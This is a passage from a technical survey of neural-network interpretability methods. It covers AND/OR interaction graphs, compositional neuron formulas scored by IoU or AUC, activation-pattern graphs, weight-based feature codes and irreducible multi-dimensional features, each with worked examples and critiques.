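The description is exact but misleading. It uses three AND patterns to express one simple rule. The weight of −1 only corrects for counting the same success twice, but it could be misread as meaning that x₁ and x₂ together count against the concept. The number of patterns also grows quickly with the number of alternatives, because an OR of k variables has a weight of 1 or −1 on every non-empty subset. Five alternatives produce 31 AND patterns.

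An *OR interaction* contributes its weight when at least one of its variables is present, so a single OR interaction on {x₁, x₂} with a weight of 1 reproduces the whole table.

The negative dividend is still useful because it distinguishes an OR from an AND. The *Shapley value*, a simpler and widely used measure of how much each input contributed to an output, divides each dividend equally among the variables in its set. For x₁ OR x₂, each variable gets 1 − ½ = ½. For x₁ AND x₂, the only non-zero dividend is 1 on the pair, so each variable again gets ½. The Shapley values alone therefore can't distinguish inputs that are alternatives from inputs that are both required.

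### Splitting the output between ANDs and ORs

The group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that developed the method later added OR interactions to it. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, set out the calculation. For every set T of kept variables, they split the output into two parts,

a(T) = ½v(T) + γ(T) and o(T) = ½v(T) − γ(T),

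where γ(T) is an adjustable number. AND interactions explain the first part and OR interactions the second. With N as the set of all variables, the weights are

- AND: Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) a(T),
- OR: −Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) o(N without T),

where both sums again run over the subsets T of S. The OR formula works with the variables that remain after T is masked, because an OR fails only when all of its variables are missing. Any choice of γ reproduces the network's output exactly, apart from a constant for the fully masked input. To choose among the possible splits, Cheng and colleagues minimise the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. LASSO, a standard regression method, uses the same kind of penalty to push small weights to zero.

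For x₁ OR x₂, moving more of the output to the OR part lowers the penalty:

| Share of output in the AND part | AND weights on {x₁}, {x₂}, {x₁, x₂} | OR weight on {x₁, x₂} | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1, 1, −1 | 0 | 3 |
| Half | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |

The method therefore finds the simple description, but its weights are not uniquely determined, as the dividends were. With ten variables, there are 1,024 masked outputs and about twice as many AND and OR weights, so many combinations of weights fit the outputs exactly. The method uses the penalty to choose among them.

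The penalty doesn't always single out one description. For example, the rule for "grocery store" is P OR (F AND S), where P is produce, F a storefront and S a sign. With AND interactions alone, the weights are 1 on {P}, 1 on {F, S} and −1 on {P, F, S}. With OR interactions alone, they are 1 on {P, F}, 1 on {P, S} and −1 on {P, F, S}. Both descriptions are exact and have a penalty of 3, and no mixture of AND and OR interactions has a lower one. The AND version shows produce and signed storefronts as two alternatives, while the OR version corresponds to the equivalent formula (P OR F) AND (P OR S) and obscures them. Which version the analyst sees may depend on where the optimisation starts.

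Each interaction joins input variables directly, so none can be an OR of ANDs. Since that is the natural form for a concept with several realisations, an analyst has to reconstruct it from the weights. A negative weight on the union of two positive patterns is a sign that the patterns are alternatives.

Even that sign appears only if one input contains both alternatives. If a photograph shows a storefront with a sign but no produce, there is no produce to mask, so its graph would contain only {F, S}. To find the full OR, the analyst has to extract graphs from many inputs and combine them. Patterns don't always carry over between inputs, because a network can treat the same variables differently in another arrangement. Ren and colleagues compared "it's just not very smart" with "it's not just very smart" in a network trained to judge sentiment. The set {just, not, very, smart} had a weight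 of −0.715 in the first sentence and 3.563 in the second.

### Recovering known patterns

Ren and colleagues tested the AND version on functions whose patterns they knew in advance. They measured overlap as the number of patterns in both the extracted and true lists, divided by the number in either.

| Test | Harsanyi dividends | Shapley interaction index |
|---|---|---|
| Sums of products | 1.00 | 0.61 |
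| Functions that also include sigmoids | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Five-layer networks trained on AND/OR rules | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| The same networks with skip connections | 0.98 | 0.90 |

The perfect score in the first row follows from algebra, because the dividends of the functions in that test are their coefficients. A typical function is x₁x₃ + x₃x₄x₅ + x₄x₆, where each variable is 0 or 1. Neither of the first two rows involves a trained network.

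The other two rows are more informative. Ren and colleagues trained networks on 100,000 random inputs for each of ten rules. Each rule was an OR of ANDs, such as "x₁ and x₂ are positive, or x₂, x₃ and x₄ are, or x₃ and x₅ are". They then checked whether the m strongest patterns matched the ANDs in the rule, where m was the true number of patterns. Because they supplied m, the test doesn't show whether the method can determine how many patterns are real.

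The high overlap is slightly surprising, because a strict OR of ANDs should also produce negative patterns, as strong as its terms, on the unions of those terms. These patterns would have counted as errors. The networks' outputs probably added up the effects of the alternatives to some extent, rather than leveling off as soon as one was present. If so, the summing root suited these networks better than a strict OR would have.

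### Exact matching is not evidence

Ren and colleagues also compared how well different explanations predict a network's output on masked inputs. For one network trained on TV news data, the mean squared error was 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ with the dividends and 130.8 with Shapley values. We learn little about the network from this comparison, because the dividends match any function exactly, including an untrained network or a table of 2ⁿ random numbers.

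The group raised this objection itself in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (Li and Zhang, 2023), acknowledging that the dividends might be "just a mathematical transformation" that splits the output into a sum. Li and Zhang reply that if the patterns represent something the network has learned, experiments should show that a few of them account for most of the output, that the same ones recur across inputs and networks, and that they push a class's score in a consistent direction.

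Finding that a small number of patterns is enough is informative because some functions need many. For example, suppose a function outputs 1 when an odd number of its variables are present and 0 otherwise. Describing it with AND interactions requires a non-zero weight on every non-empty subset of the variables, which means 1,023 patterns for ten variables. The graph would still match the function exactly, but it would be too large to be useful.

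Several papers from the group derive conditions under which a few patterns are enough. According to Cheng and colleagues, three conditions keep the number of strong AND interactions to the order of nᵖ, with p between 1.5 and 2, instead of 2ⁿ. The network must have no interactions above a certain size, its average score must rise as more variables become visible, and that score must not collapse when many variables are hidden. The odd-number function breaks the second condition because its output alternates between 0 and 1 as variables appear. A well-trained classifier would usually come closer to meeting that condition, because a picture is generally easier to recognise when fewer parts are hidden.

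### How many patterns real networks need

In August 2026, Zhang, Ren and Lou reported the group's largest test so far in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*. They studied four image classifiers, language models with up to 14 billion parameters, and PointNet, which classifies objects from 3D point clouds. They used ten variables for images and text and nine for point clouds. They fitted the AND and OR weights together, minimising the total absolute weight while keeping the error on every masked input to at most 2% of the average gap between the output on a full input and on a fully masked one.

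Depending on the model, an input had between 10.2 and 79.1 *salient* interactions on average, out of about 2,000 possible ones for ten variables. The number did not depend much on the model's size. Using only the 100 strongest interactions for each input, Zhang and colleagues reproduced the outputs on all the masked inputs with an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit.

These numbers support the claim that few patterns suffice, but with some reservations. The fit used every masked input, so the R² measures how well 100 terms summarise the outputs, not how well they predict new ones. A simpler model might also fit well. For ten variables, a model with one term for each variable and one for each pair would have only 55 terms. Comparing the two would show how much of the fit comes from choosing the right combinations. The number of salient interactions also depends on the analyst's threshold.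 Li and Zhang counted interactions with at least 5% of the strength of the strongest one, and found about 20 to 80 per input.

The graph also depends on which parts of the input are chosen as variables. For images, Zhang and colleagues divided an early layer into a 5 × 5 grid and masked only the ten blocks with the highest average activation, leaving the other 15 visible throughout. For text, they picked ten meaningful words or phrases by hand. The graph therefore describes how the network combines these ten parts, given the rest of the input.

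### Do the patterns recur?

The most relevant test for an analyst who wants a list of alternatives is whether the same interactions recur across inputs. Zhang and colleagues built a dictionary of the 100 interactions most often salient for a class, then measured what share of each input's salient interactions it contained. The dictionary covered 83.0% for faces with eyeglasses (50 photographs, divided into nine parts such as the nose and the left eye) and 68.7% for motorbikes (100 point clouds).

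With nine variables there are only about 1,000 possible interactions, so a random dictionary of 100 would cover about a tenth of them, far less than the observed coverage. However, Zhang and colleagues don't describe testing the dictionary on inputs they had not used to build it, and with 50 or 100 inputs, using the same ones for both could raise the coverage somewhat. The dictionary also lacks about a third of the salient interactions for motorbikes, so it is not a complete list of the patterns the network uses for that class.

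Li and Zhang had earlier found similar coverage, usually 60% to 80% with dictionaries of 30 to 100 patterns. They also checked whether patterns salient in one network were salient in another network trained for the same task. Roughly half were at their lowest threshold and up to 95% at the highest, compared with less than 5% for random sets of the same size. Within a class, a pattern usually had the same sign in more than 80% of the inputs where it was salient. In PointNet, for example, the set {light, front wheel, mid frame} raised the score for "motorbike" in five examples, while {handle, front wheel, front frame} usually lowered it.

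They then looked for cases where the patterns should not recur. When they gave some of the training examples random labels, or added noise to the inputs, the patterns became less consistent across inputs. A third experiment recoloured photographs so that every bird was blue and every background without a bird was red. Networks trained on these pictures relied much less on combinations of image patches, presumably because colour alone was enough. The dividends match the output exactly in all of these cases, so the recurrence tests measure something that exact matching doesn't.

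Patterns seem to recur less across networks when the comparison includes the size of their effects. Ren and colleagues trained pairs of identical five-layer networks from different random starting weights. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity of their AND effects was between 0.25 and 0.38 on three datasets. The comparison included the many weak patterns, which may explain some of this difference. A pattern found in one training run may still be specific to that run, so analysts should extract graphs from several runs before making a claim about a type of network.

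### Small changes in the prompt

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested stability in another way, by giving language models multiple-choice questions in two formats that differed only in details such as "Answers" or "ANSWERS". The variables were the words of the question and the options, which were the same in both formats. The paper counted an interaction as unstable if its sign changed or its size more than doubled or fell by more than half.

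In the individual cases examined, 60% to 80% of the salient interactions were unstable even though the model's answer stayed the same. Across the whole sample, when the answer changed, about half of the salient interactions reversed sign and only 2.7% to 6.8% remained stable. In one question about which animal does not lay eggs, the weight of {lay, eggs} went from 0.62 to 0.61, while the weight of {NOT, lay, eggs, dogs} fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

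Qin and colleagues conclude that the models' inner workings are less reliable than their answers suggest. (The paper comes from Tongji University, but its corresponding author has also published with Zhang, so it isn't fully independent of the Shanghai Jiao Tong group.) The instability could instead come from the method. An AND weight for k variables is a signed sum of 2ᵏ outputs. If each output shifts independently by a typical amount σ, the weight shifts by about 2^(k/2) × σ, which is 4σ for four variables and 8σ for six. Slight changes in the outputs could cause large changes in the weights of patterns with many variables, without changing how the model reaches its answer. The LASSO-style penalty may reduce this effect but is unlikely to remove it.

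Other results suggest that complex patterns are less reliable. Qin and colleagues found that interactions among many variables were the most sensitive to the format. Zhang and colleagues trained two copies of an image classifier on separate halves of a dataset. The copies shared over 70% of the effects of single variables but only about a third of the effects of six-variable interactions.

*How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes removing increasing shares of two networks' parameters. Accuracy held up while the networks were losing mainly interactions among four or more variables, and fell when they began to lose interactions among one to three. About half of the lost complex interactions had raised the score and half had lowered it, so their effects largely cancelled out. An analyst should therefore be slow to treat a pattern of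 five or six variables as a realisation unless it recurs under small changes to the input. This test can, however, exclude a genuine realisation with many parts.

### Masking values and running time

Changing the baseline values can change the graph's patterns and weights, even when the function and input stay the same. Take a function that multiplies its two inputs, and suppose that both inputs are 2. With a baseline of 0, the output is 4 when both variables are present and 0 otherwise, so the graph is a pure AND, with {x₁, x₂} as its only pattern and a weight of 4. With a baseline of 1, the outputs are 1, 2, 2 and 4, so the graph has a constant of 1, separate contributions of 1 from {x₁} and {x₂}, and a smaller joint effect of 1 from {x₁, x₂}.

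Ren and colleagues used this freedom to reduce the total absolute weight. They started with each variable's average as its baseline and adjusted it within a narrow range (the squared change could be at most 1% of the variable's variance). This made the graphs noticeably simpler, so some of their simplicity comes from the choice of baselines. Before relying on a pattern, an analyst should repeat the extraction with several reasonable baselines, such as the average, zero and a blurred version of the picture, and check that the pattern remains.

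Running time limits the method to a small number of variables. Ten variables need 1,024 runs of the network for each input, 20 need about a million, and 30 need about a billion. Ren and colleagues describe the method as far from computationally efficient, though it is fast when there are few variables. Computing one graph took about 0.02 seconds for a small network on census data, and about 4 seconds for a face divided into parts. Grouping pixels or words into larger variables reduces the number of runs, but the graph then can't show alternatives within a group. For example, if "storefront" is a single variable, the graph can't show that the network responds to either the sign or the awning.

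### Input patterns and internal states

Two networks with the same outputs on all the masked inputs have the same graph, even if their internal structures differ. This is true of the two networks for "grocery store" described earlier, only one of which has a separate neuron for signed storefronts.

Zhang and colleagues accept this limit. They describe the interactions as a property of the whole network, not of particular neurons or circuits, and add that other descriptions of the same network are possible. They also argue that interactions may be more fundamental than neurons because they carry over between networks. This argument is reasonable if the aim is to compare what networks compute. But interactions don't help an analyst find where a network holds a concept, which the analyst needs to know to monitor or edit it.

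The graph can still guide that search by helping the analyst pick out patterns that might be sufficient on their own. A positive weight doesn't prove that a pattern is sufficient, because the root adds weights together and a pattern may raise the score without ever deciding the outcome. The analyst can check directly by masking every variable outside the pattern and seeing whether the network still recognises the concept. The next step is to collect inputs for each sufficient pattern and compare their activations, using the clustering and intervention methods described earlier. If produce and signed storefronts activate different groups of neurons, and disabling one group leaves the other pattern working, the two patterns are probably separate realisations.

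The variables in the formula could also be components of the network, such as attention heads, instead of parts of the input, with noising in place of masking. For two components, the dividend of the pair shows which of the three gates in the circuit experiments they form. In the toy gates described earlier, it is 1 for an AND, −1 for an OR and 0 for an ADDER. The test needs only four runs per prompt, and unlike removing one edge at a time, it shows directly whether the second component makes up for the loss of the first. Computing every dividend for the three name movers and eight backup name movers in GPT-2 small would take 2,048 runs per prompt, which is practical for a model of that size. A negative weight between two heads would not prove that each can supply the name alone, because the counterweights described earlier would also produce a negative weight.

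## Logical formulas, activation graphs and weight codes as other descriptions

Some formats describe the parts inside a network, which the AND/OR graph does not. Researchers have written logical formulas for single neurons, drawn graphs of which neurons are active in each layer, and read formulas from a network's weights.

### A formula for one neuron

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, searched for formulas that are true wherever a neuron is highly active. They studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier trained to recognise scenes. Each neuron produces a map of activations across the picture. They enlarged this map to the size of the picture and marked the pixels where the activation was in the neuron's top 0.5%. The concepts in the formulas came from a dataset with pixel-by-pixel labels for 1,105 kinds of scene,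 object, part and colour.

They scored each formula by its *intersection over union* (IoU),

IoU = |N ∩ L| / |N ∪ L|,

where N is the set of pixels where the neuron is highly active and L is the set where the formula is true. A perfect match scores 1.

Mu and Andreas couldn't test every formula because there are too many, so they used *beam search*. It scores each concept on its own, keeps the best ten, extends each by one more concept with AND, OR or AND NOT, and again keeps the best ten. For neuron 483, "water" scored 0.14, "water OR river" scored 0.15, and "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" scored 0.16. The neuron seems to detect water that isn't blue. It also contributes strongly to the label "swimming hole", and when the researchers made the water blue in a picture of a swimming hole, several networks labeled it "grotto" instead.

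An OR in one of these formulas can mean several things. Neuron 192 has the formula "skyscraper OR lighthouse OR water tower", which lists facets of one concept, tall structures. Neuron 102 has "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three contain vertical rails, which the dataset has no label for. Neuron 314 has "operating room OR castle OR bathroom" and looks polysemantic. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts.

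None of these ORs shows that a concept has several realisations, because each describes the inputs to a single neuron. An analyst can instead look for one concept in the formulas of several neurons and then test whether each neuron can represent it alone. This search misses any concept that several neurons represent jointly, as Mu and Andreas acknowledge.

The search also restricts the form of the rule because it adds one concept at a time. It can produce the earlier "grocery store" rule, (F AND S) OR P, but not (A AND B) OR (C AND D), because in any order the last step would have to add two concepts at once. If a neuron follows the second kind of rule, the search will find only an approximate formula, however long it runs.

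### Why longer formulas score higher

In ResNet-18, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten. Some of this gain came from more informative descriptions. For example, neuron 106 looked like a bullring detector with one concept (IoU 0.05), but the ten-concept formula showed that it responds to sports fields in general, except football fields (IoU 0.17).

But the score can also rise when the added concept is a poor match. Suppose a formula has a score of *s*, and the search uses OR to add a concept that covers *a* new pixels where the neuron is highly active and *b* new pixels where it isn't. The intersection grows by *a*, but the union grows only by *b*, because it already included all the highly active pixels. So the score rises whenever *a*/*b* is greater than *s*. At a score of 0.06, adding a concept that covers 7 new pixels where the neuron is highly active and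 100 where it isn't still raises the score.

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, warn that longer formulas can raise the IoU artificially, and they limit theirs to three concepts. An analyst who wants longer formulas could add a concept only if it also improves the score on pictures not used in the search. Even then, a formula with ten concepts may be harder to interpret than a shorter, less accurate one.

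### One formula for each activation range

The top 0.5% of activations is a small part of a neuron's behaviour. La Rosa and colleagues used k-means to divide each neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, and searched for a separate formula for each range.

In ResNet-18, the weakest activation range had the highest average IoU, 0.27, compared with 0.09 for the strongest. However, the formulas for the weakest range were mostly lists of common colours and backgrounds, such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey". The same kind of formula appeared in every range of untrained networks, so La Rosa and colleagues treat it as the default for random activations. They found such defaults in 93% of the weakest ranges and 37% of the next weakest, but in almost none of the others.

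The high scores probably reflect the size of the regions. Two unrelated regions that each cover 40% of the pixels would have an IoU of about 0.25 by chance. An IoU therefore means little without a baseline, such as the score of the best formula for the same range in an untrained network.

The stronger ranges were more informative. Neuron 455 responded to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose, while neuron 368 responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different activation strengths. Across all five ranges, La Rosa and colleagues judged about 85% of neurons polysemantic, though they caution that such judgements are subjective. A formula for the top range alone may omit much of what a neuron does.

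They also tested the formulas by hiding everything in the picture outside the region that the formula describes. If the neuron's activations stay the same, that region is enough to produce them. For the strongest range, the average cosine similarity between the activations before and after was 0.58, where 1 would mean no change in their pattern. The formulas captured part of what drives the neurons, but the rest of the picture also mattered.

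### Ranking inputs instead of outlining concepts

The overlap score suits neurons that produce a map of the picture. *CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating textual explanations of neurons, says the score applies mainly to convolutional neurons and needs images with the concepts outlined. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced INVERT, which needs only a list of the concepts present in each input.

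INVERT scores a formula by its AUC, the probability that a random input for which the formula is true activates the neuron more than a random input for which it is false. For example, suppose a neuron's activations are 0.9 and 0.4 on two pictures of dogs, and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 on three pictures without dogs. The dog picture has the higher activation in five of the six dog/non-dog pairs, so the AUC for "dog" is 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level. INVERT also builds its formulas by beam search.

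Bykov and colleagues tested INVERT on output neurons, whose correct labels are known. In three image classifiers, INVERT found the right class for 73% to 87% of the neurons, while Network Dissection, the single-concept method that Mu and Andreas extended, found it for about 19%. Network Dissection was at a disadvantage because the researchers had to make the outlines it needs from rectangular boxes. In two networks trained to outline objects, the scores were much closer, at 98.8% and 95.1% in one and equal in the other.

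INVERT tends to select narrow formulas. Suppose a neuron has an AUC of 0.99 for lemons and 0.97 for tennis balls, and both classes are small and equally common. "Lemon OR tennis ball" would score about 0.98, so the search would return "lemon" and leave out tennis balls. Bykov and colleagues found that the best AUC usually came from a single class. To counter this, they require the formula to be true for a minimum share of the inputs. Under that condition, adding concepts raises the score, but broader formulas are still less precise.

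INVERT also uses the Mann–Whitney test to check statistical significance. The test gives the probability of an AUC at least as far from 0.5 as the observed one if the neuron's activation were unrelated to the formula. For one neuron in a vision transformer, a deliberately poor explanation had a p-value of 0.35, while INVERT's explanations all had p-values below 0.005.

This test assumes that the analyst chose the formula before looking at the data, but INVERT picks the best of many. Bykov and colleagues used 1,000 image classes and 473 broader categories. Even if a neuron responded to none of them, about 74 of these 1,473 labels would on average pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. An analyst can avoid this problem by choosing the formula on half of the inputs and testing it on the other half. Even then, a low p-value shows only that the neuron and the formula are related, and a weak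 relationship can be significant in a large dataset.

### Extensions since 2025

Recent work has made the search exact and reduced the need for human labels. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) calculate upper and lower limits on the IoU that each partial formula could still reach. They discard any partial formula whose upper limit is below another's lower limit, so the search can't miss the best formula of the permitted form and length.

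With about 1,200 concepts that often overlapped, beam search returned a different formula from the exact search for 9% of neurons in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161. The scores hardly differed. For the ResNet-18 neurons whose formulas differed, the average score was 0.073 with beam search and 0.077 with the exact search. The exact search took about 96 minutes per neuron, compared with two minutes for a beam search guided by similar limits.

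The differences can still affect the interpretation. For one neuron, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", while the exact search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", with the same score. The dataset has no ball pits in dining rooms, so it provides no evidence about how the neuron would respond to one. The exact search applied the dining room exception only to flowers, which do appear in dining rooms in the dataset. It guarantees the highest IoU but not the most accurate account of the neuron, so the problems with long formulas and large regions remain.

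In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, also from 2025, La Rosa and Gilpin replace human outlines with those of a segmentation model, which marks whatever concepts the user lists. An analyst who suspects that neuron 102 detects vertical rails could add that label and run the search again. In a scene classifier, the average IoU for the strongest activation range was 0.079 with the segmentation model's outlines and 0.070 with human ones. Each score uses different outlines, so this doesn't prove that the segmentation model leads to better formulas. Its errors can also end up in the neuron's explanation.

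### Graphs of on/off patterns

Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the Compositional Structure Of Deep Neural Networks*, describe whole layers instead of single neurons. For each input, they record which neurons in each layer are on. Every on/off pattern that occurs in the dataset becomes a node in a graph, and an edge joins two patterns in successive layers if some input produces both. Each input then follows one path through the graph.

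The format can distinguish the two "grocery store" networks that have identical AND/OR graphs. In the network with separate detectors for produce and signed storefronts, the first layer has these patterns:

| Photograph | Produce and storefront detectors | Final neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Produce only | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Signed storefront only | 0, 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0 |

Three paths lead to the same final state, but the third path in the table combines the two alternatives and is not another realisation. If k alternatives can occur together, they can produce up to 2ᵏ − 1 paths, so counting paths can greatly overstate the number of realisations. The network with a single neuron has no first layer of detectors, so its graph has only that neuron's on and off states.

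Craighero and colleagues also give an algorithm for grouping inputs by their patterns, starting with the last layer. If inputs with the same pattern receive different labels from the network, the algorithm splits them by their patterns in the layer before. It continues backwards as long as this makes the groups purer, and stops once all the inputs in a group have the same label. In the "grocery store" network it would stop immediately and leave produce and signed storefronts in one group. An analyst looking for realisations would have to trace the paths further back than the algorithm.

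They tested the algorithm on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with five-layer networks of at most 32 neurons per layer. The average group contained three to five images, although the largest had up to 2,000. If every group were a realisation, each digit would have hundreds of realisations. Most misclassified images were in groups of one, so a very small group may be a useful sign of an unusual input.

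The groups are small because a change in one neuron's state creates a new pattern. Even a layer of 32 neurons has about 4.3 billion possible patterns. Chang and colleagues reduce this problem with relaxed decision regions, which ignore most of the neurons.

### Reading a formula from the weights

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) extract logical formulas from the signs of a network's weights, without running the network. They study networks with one *hidden layer* between the inputs and the output. They hypothesize that such a network computes each AND in a formula on a particular set of hidden neurons, which they call the AND's *code*. All the inputs to that AND have similar weights on those neurons. They call this scheme *feature channel coding*.

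Take the formula (A AND B) OR (C AND D), where each variable is 1 if true and 0 if false. Three hidden neurons are enough:

| Hidden neuron | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Weight on D | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Each neuron adds its weighted inputs and its bias, then replaces a negative result with 0. The output neuron adds the three results and returns "true" if the total is at least 2.

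If only A and B are true, neurons 1 and 2 each produce 1 and neuron 3 produces 0, for a total of 2. If only C and D are true, neurons 2 and 3 together produce 2. If only A and C are true, neuron 2 alone produces 1, which isn't enough. The remaining inputs also give the right answers. For example, when three variables are true, one pair is complete and the total is 3.

To decode the formula, the analyst compares the columns. A and B both have positive weights on neurons 1 and 2, so they belong together and their code is {1, 2}. C and D have the code {2, 3}. The negative biases indicate ANDs, because one true variable isn't enough to overcome a bias of −1, whereas an OR needs almost no bias. The output neuron joins the two ANDs with an OR. Neuron 2 is polysemantic, but the codes still differ. Switching off neuron 1 disables A AND B but leaves C AND D working, as we would expect of two realisations.

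### Formulas recovered from trained networks

Adler and colleagues tested whether training produces such codes by training a network with 16 inputs and 16 hidden neurons on an OR of eight ANDs, each with two variables. The code for x₃ AND x₁₁ used hidden neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, and the code for x₉ AND x₁₃ used 0, 6, 8 and 14. The codes overlapped even though the network had enough hidden neurons to give each AND its own.

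The network also had hidden neurons that lowered the output when active, making the answer "true" less likely. In these neurons, the two variables of an AND usually had weights of opposite sign, so their effects cancelled when both were present. If only one was present, the neuron could become active, which helped the network reject inputs with one variable from each of two ANDs.

To recover a formula, Adler and colleagues ignored the signs of the first-layer weights and paired each input with the input whose column of weights was most similar to its own. When the network had enough training data to learn the formula well, this nearly always recovered all the pairs. But the method requires knowing in advance that every AND has two variables and that each variable appears once.

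The weights may not have the same form as the formula that generated the data. Another network learned a formula that begins (x₃ OR x₁₁) AND (x₉ OR x₁₂). Its hidden neurons detected cases where both variables of an OR were false, and the output neuron returned "false" if any such case occurred. This is logically equivalent to the formula, but Adler and colleagues had expected the hidden layer to compute the ORs. Although x₃ and x₁₁ are alternatives in the formula, they share one code in the network and have no separate internal states.

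Codes become harder to identify as a formula grows. Adler and colleagues also tested ANDs of four variables in networks with 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons. Training errors began to accumulate when the number of ANDs reached the number of hidden neurons. In the network with 32 hidden neurons, about half had positive output weights, and about half of the weights in those neurons were positive. That is enough for roughly two coding neurons per AND at 32 ANDs, and the trained networks had almost exactly two. But signs alone are weak evidence of a code near this limit, because if they were random, about one of the roughly 16 neurons with positive output weights would still have positive weights on all four variables of any given AND.

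The largest network with decoded features had 128 inputs and 128 hidden neurons. Adler and colleagues trained it to detect whether a string of zeros and ones contained four consecutive ones. Such a run could start in 125 places. On average, each place had a code of about 13 neurons and shared only two or three of those neurons with any other place's code. Across 50 training runs, a decoder that used these codes identified the exact starting places, or correctly reported none, for 83% of inputs. The network had learned where the four ones were, although its training labels only indicated whether they were present. "Four in a row" is therefore a good candidate for a concept with many realisations, but an analyst would still need to switch off one code at a time and check whether the others keep working.

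These examples are far smaller than current language models, and their inputs have known meanings. If an embedding layer mixes the inputs, Adler and colleagues can undo the mixing by multiplying the first weight matrix by the embedding matrix. Analyzing deeper layers also requires knowing which features the previous layer computed. Adler and colleagues describe a procedure for finding these features but leave its central step unsolved. They suggest using a sparse autoencoder for that step, which would bring back the problem of splitting and absorption.

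### Comparison of the formats

The table also includes the formats from earlier sections. Among the internal formats, neuron formulas are the easiest to apply to a trained image classifier, while weight codes give the most detail about how a small network combines its inputs.

| Format | What it describes | What it needs | How it shows alternatives | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND/OR graph | The output for one input | Masking of input variables | Separate AND patterns or an OR interaction | Doesn't locate the concept inside the network |
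| Gate-labelled circuit | Connections between components | Clean and corrupted prompts | OR gates | Can label alternatives for different inputs as ADDER |
| Tree-structured dictionary | Latents in one layer | Activations and a trained autoencoder | Several children of one parent | Imposes a tree even if the network has none |
| Neuron formula scored by overlap | Where one neuron is active | Outlines of each concept | OR between concepts | Rewards long formulas and large regions |
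| Neuron formula scored by ranking | Which inputs activate one neuron most | Concept labels for each input | OR between concepts | Favours one narrow concept and can hide others |
| Activation-pattern graph | On/off states across layers | Activations and the network's own labels | Different paths to the same later pattern | Gives many inputs a path of their own |
| Feature channel codes | The formula that a hidden layer computes | Weights and inputs with known meanings | A separate code for each AND | Codes become crowded, and deeper layers remain unsolved |

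## When a concept does not split into parts

Every format in the table above describes a concept as a list of parts, such as patterns, latents or codes, but some concepts do not fit this format well. The best-known example is the days of the week, whose activations lie in order around a circle in several language models. Listing seven separate directions leaves out the order of the days and any states between them.

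### Reducible features

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define when a multi-dimensional feature is really several smaller ones. They treat a feature as a function f that assigns a vector to each input on which the feature is active. Over many inputs, these vectors form a cloud of points. The analyst may rotate and shift the cloud, then divide its coordinates into two groups, a and b. The feature is *reducible* if some choice of rotation, shift and division meets at least one of two conditions:

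- The feature is *separable*, meaning that a and b are statistically independent: p(a, b) = p(a)p(b).
- The feature is a *mixture*: p(a, b) = w p₁(a)δ(b) + (1 − w) p₂(a, b), where w is between 0 and 1 and the two terms cover regions that do not overlap.

δ(b) means that b is exactly zero, so in a mixture a share w of the inputs lies in a flat set with fewer dimensions and the rest lies elsewhere. Engels and colleagues give the breed of a dog as an example of a mixture, if each breed has its own direction and no dog has two breeds. Their example of a separable feature is the latitude and longitude of a place, which vary independently but always occur together, so they aren't a mixture. A feature that is neither separable nor a mixture is *irreducible*.

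Engels and colleagues do not discuss AND/OR graphs, so what follows extends their definitions and is not one of their results. A mixture fits an OR node with one child for each part. Independent parts need no OR, because the analyst can describe each one separately. If two independent parts take 20 values each, separate lists have 40 entries in total, while a joint list has 400. A feature that is neither separable nor a mixture should stay a single node with coordinates.

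The categories can also combine. In one test on artificial data, Engels and colleagues placed half the points on a circle in one plane and the other half on a circle in a perpendicular plane. The natural description is an OR with two children, each a whole circle.

These definitions are purely statistical, as Engels and colleagues acknowledge. Even a perfect mixture doesn't show that later layers use the parts separately, so the claim that the concept is an OR of those parts still needs the intervention tests described earlier.

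### The separability and mixture indices

Real activations are noisy and rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes. The *separability index* is

S(f) = min I(a; b),

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that a reveals about b, and the minimum is over all rotations. A low value means that the feature is close to separable.

Suppose a feature consists of four equally common points at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Knowing the first coordinate doesn't help predict the second, so the mutual information is 0. After a rotation of 45 degrees, the points lie on the two axes. We can now tell from the first coordinate whether the second is zero, and the mutual information is 1 bit. The index uses the smaller value, 0, so the feature is separable.

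A circular plot alone does not prove that a feature is irreducible, because two independent yes-or-no parts can produce four points evenly spaced around a circle. If a model arranged the four seasons this way, they would split into two such parts. Seven equally common days on a circle can't split like this, because two independent parts with m and n values produce m × n combinations, and 7 is prime.

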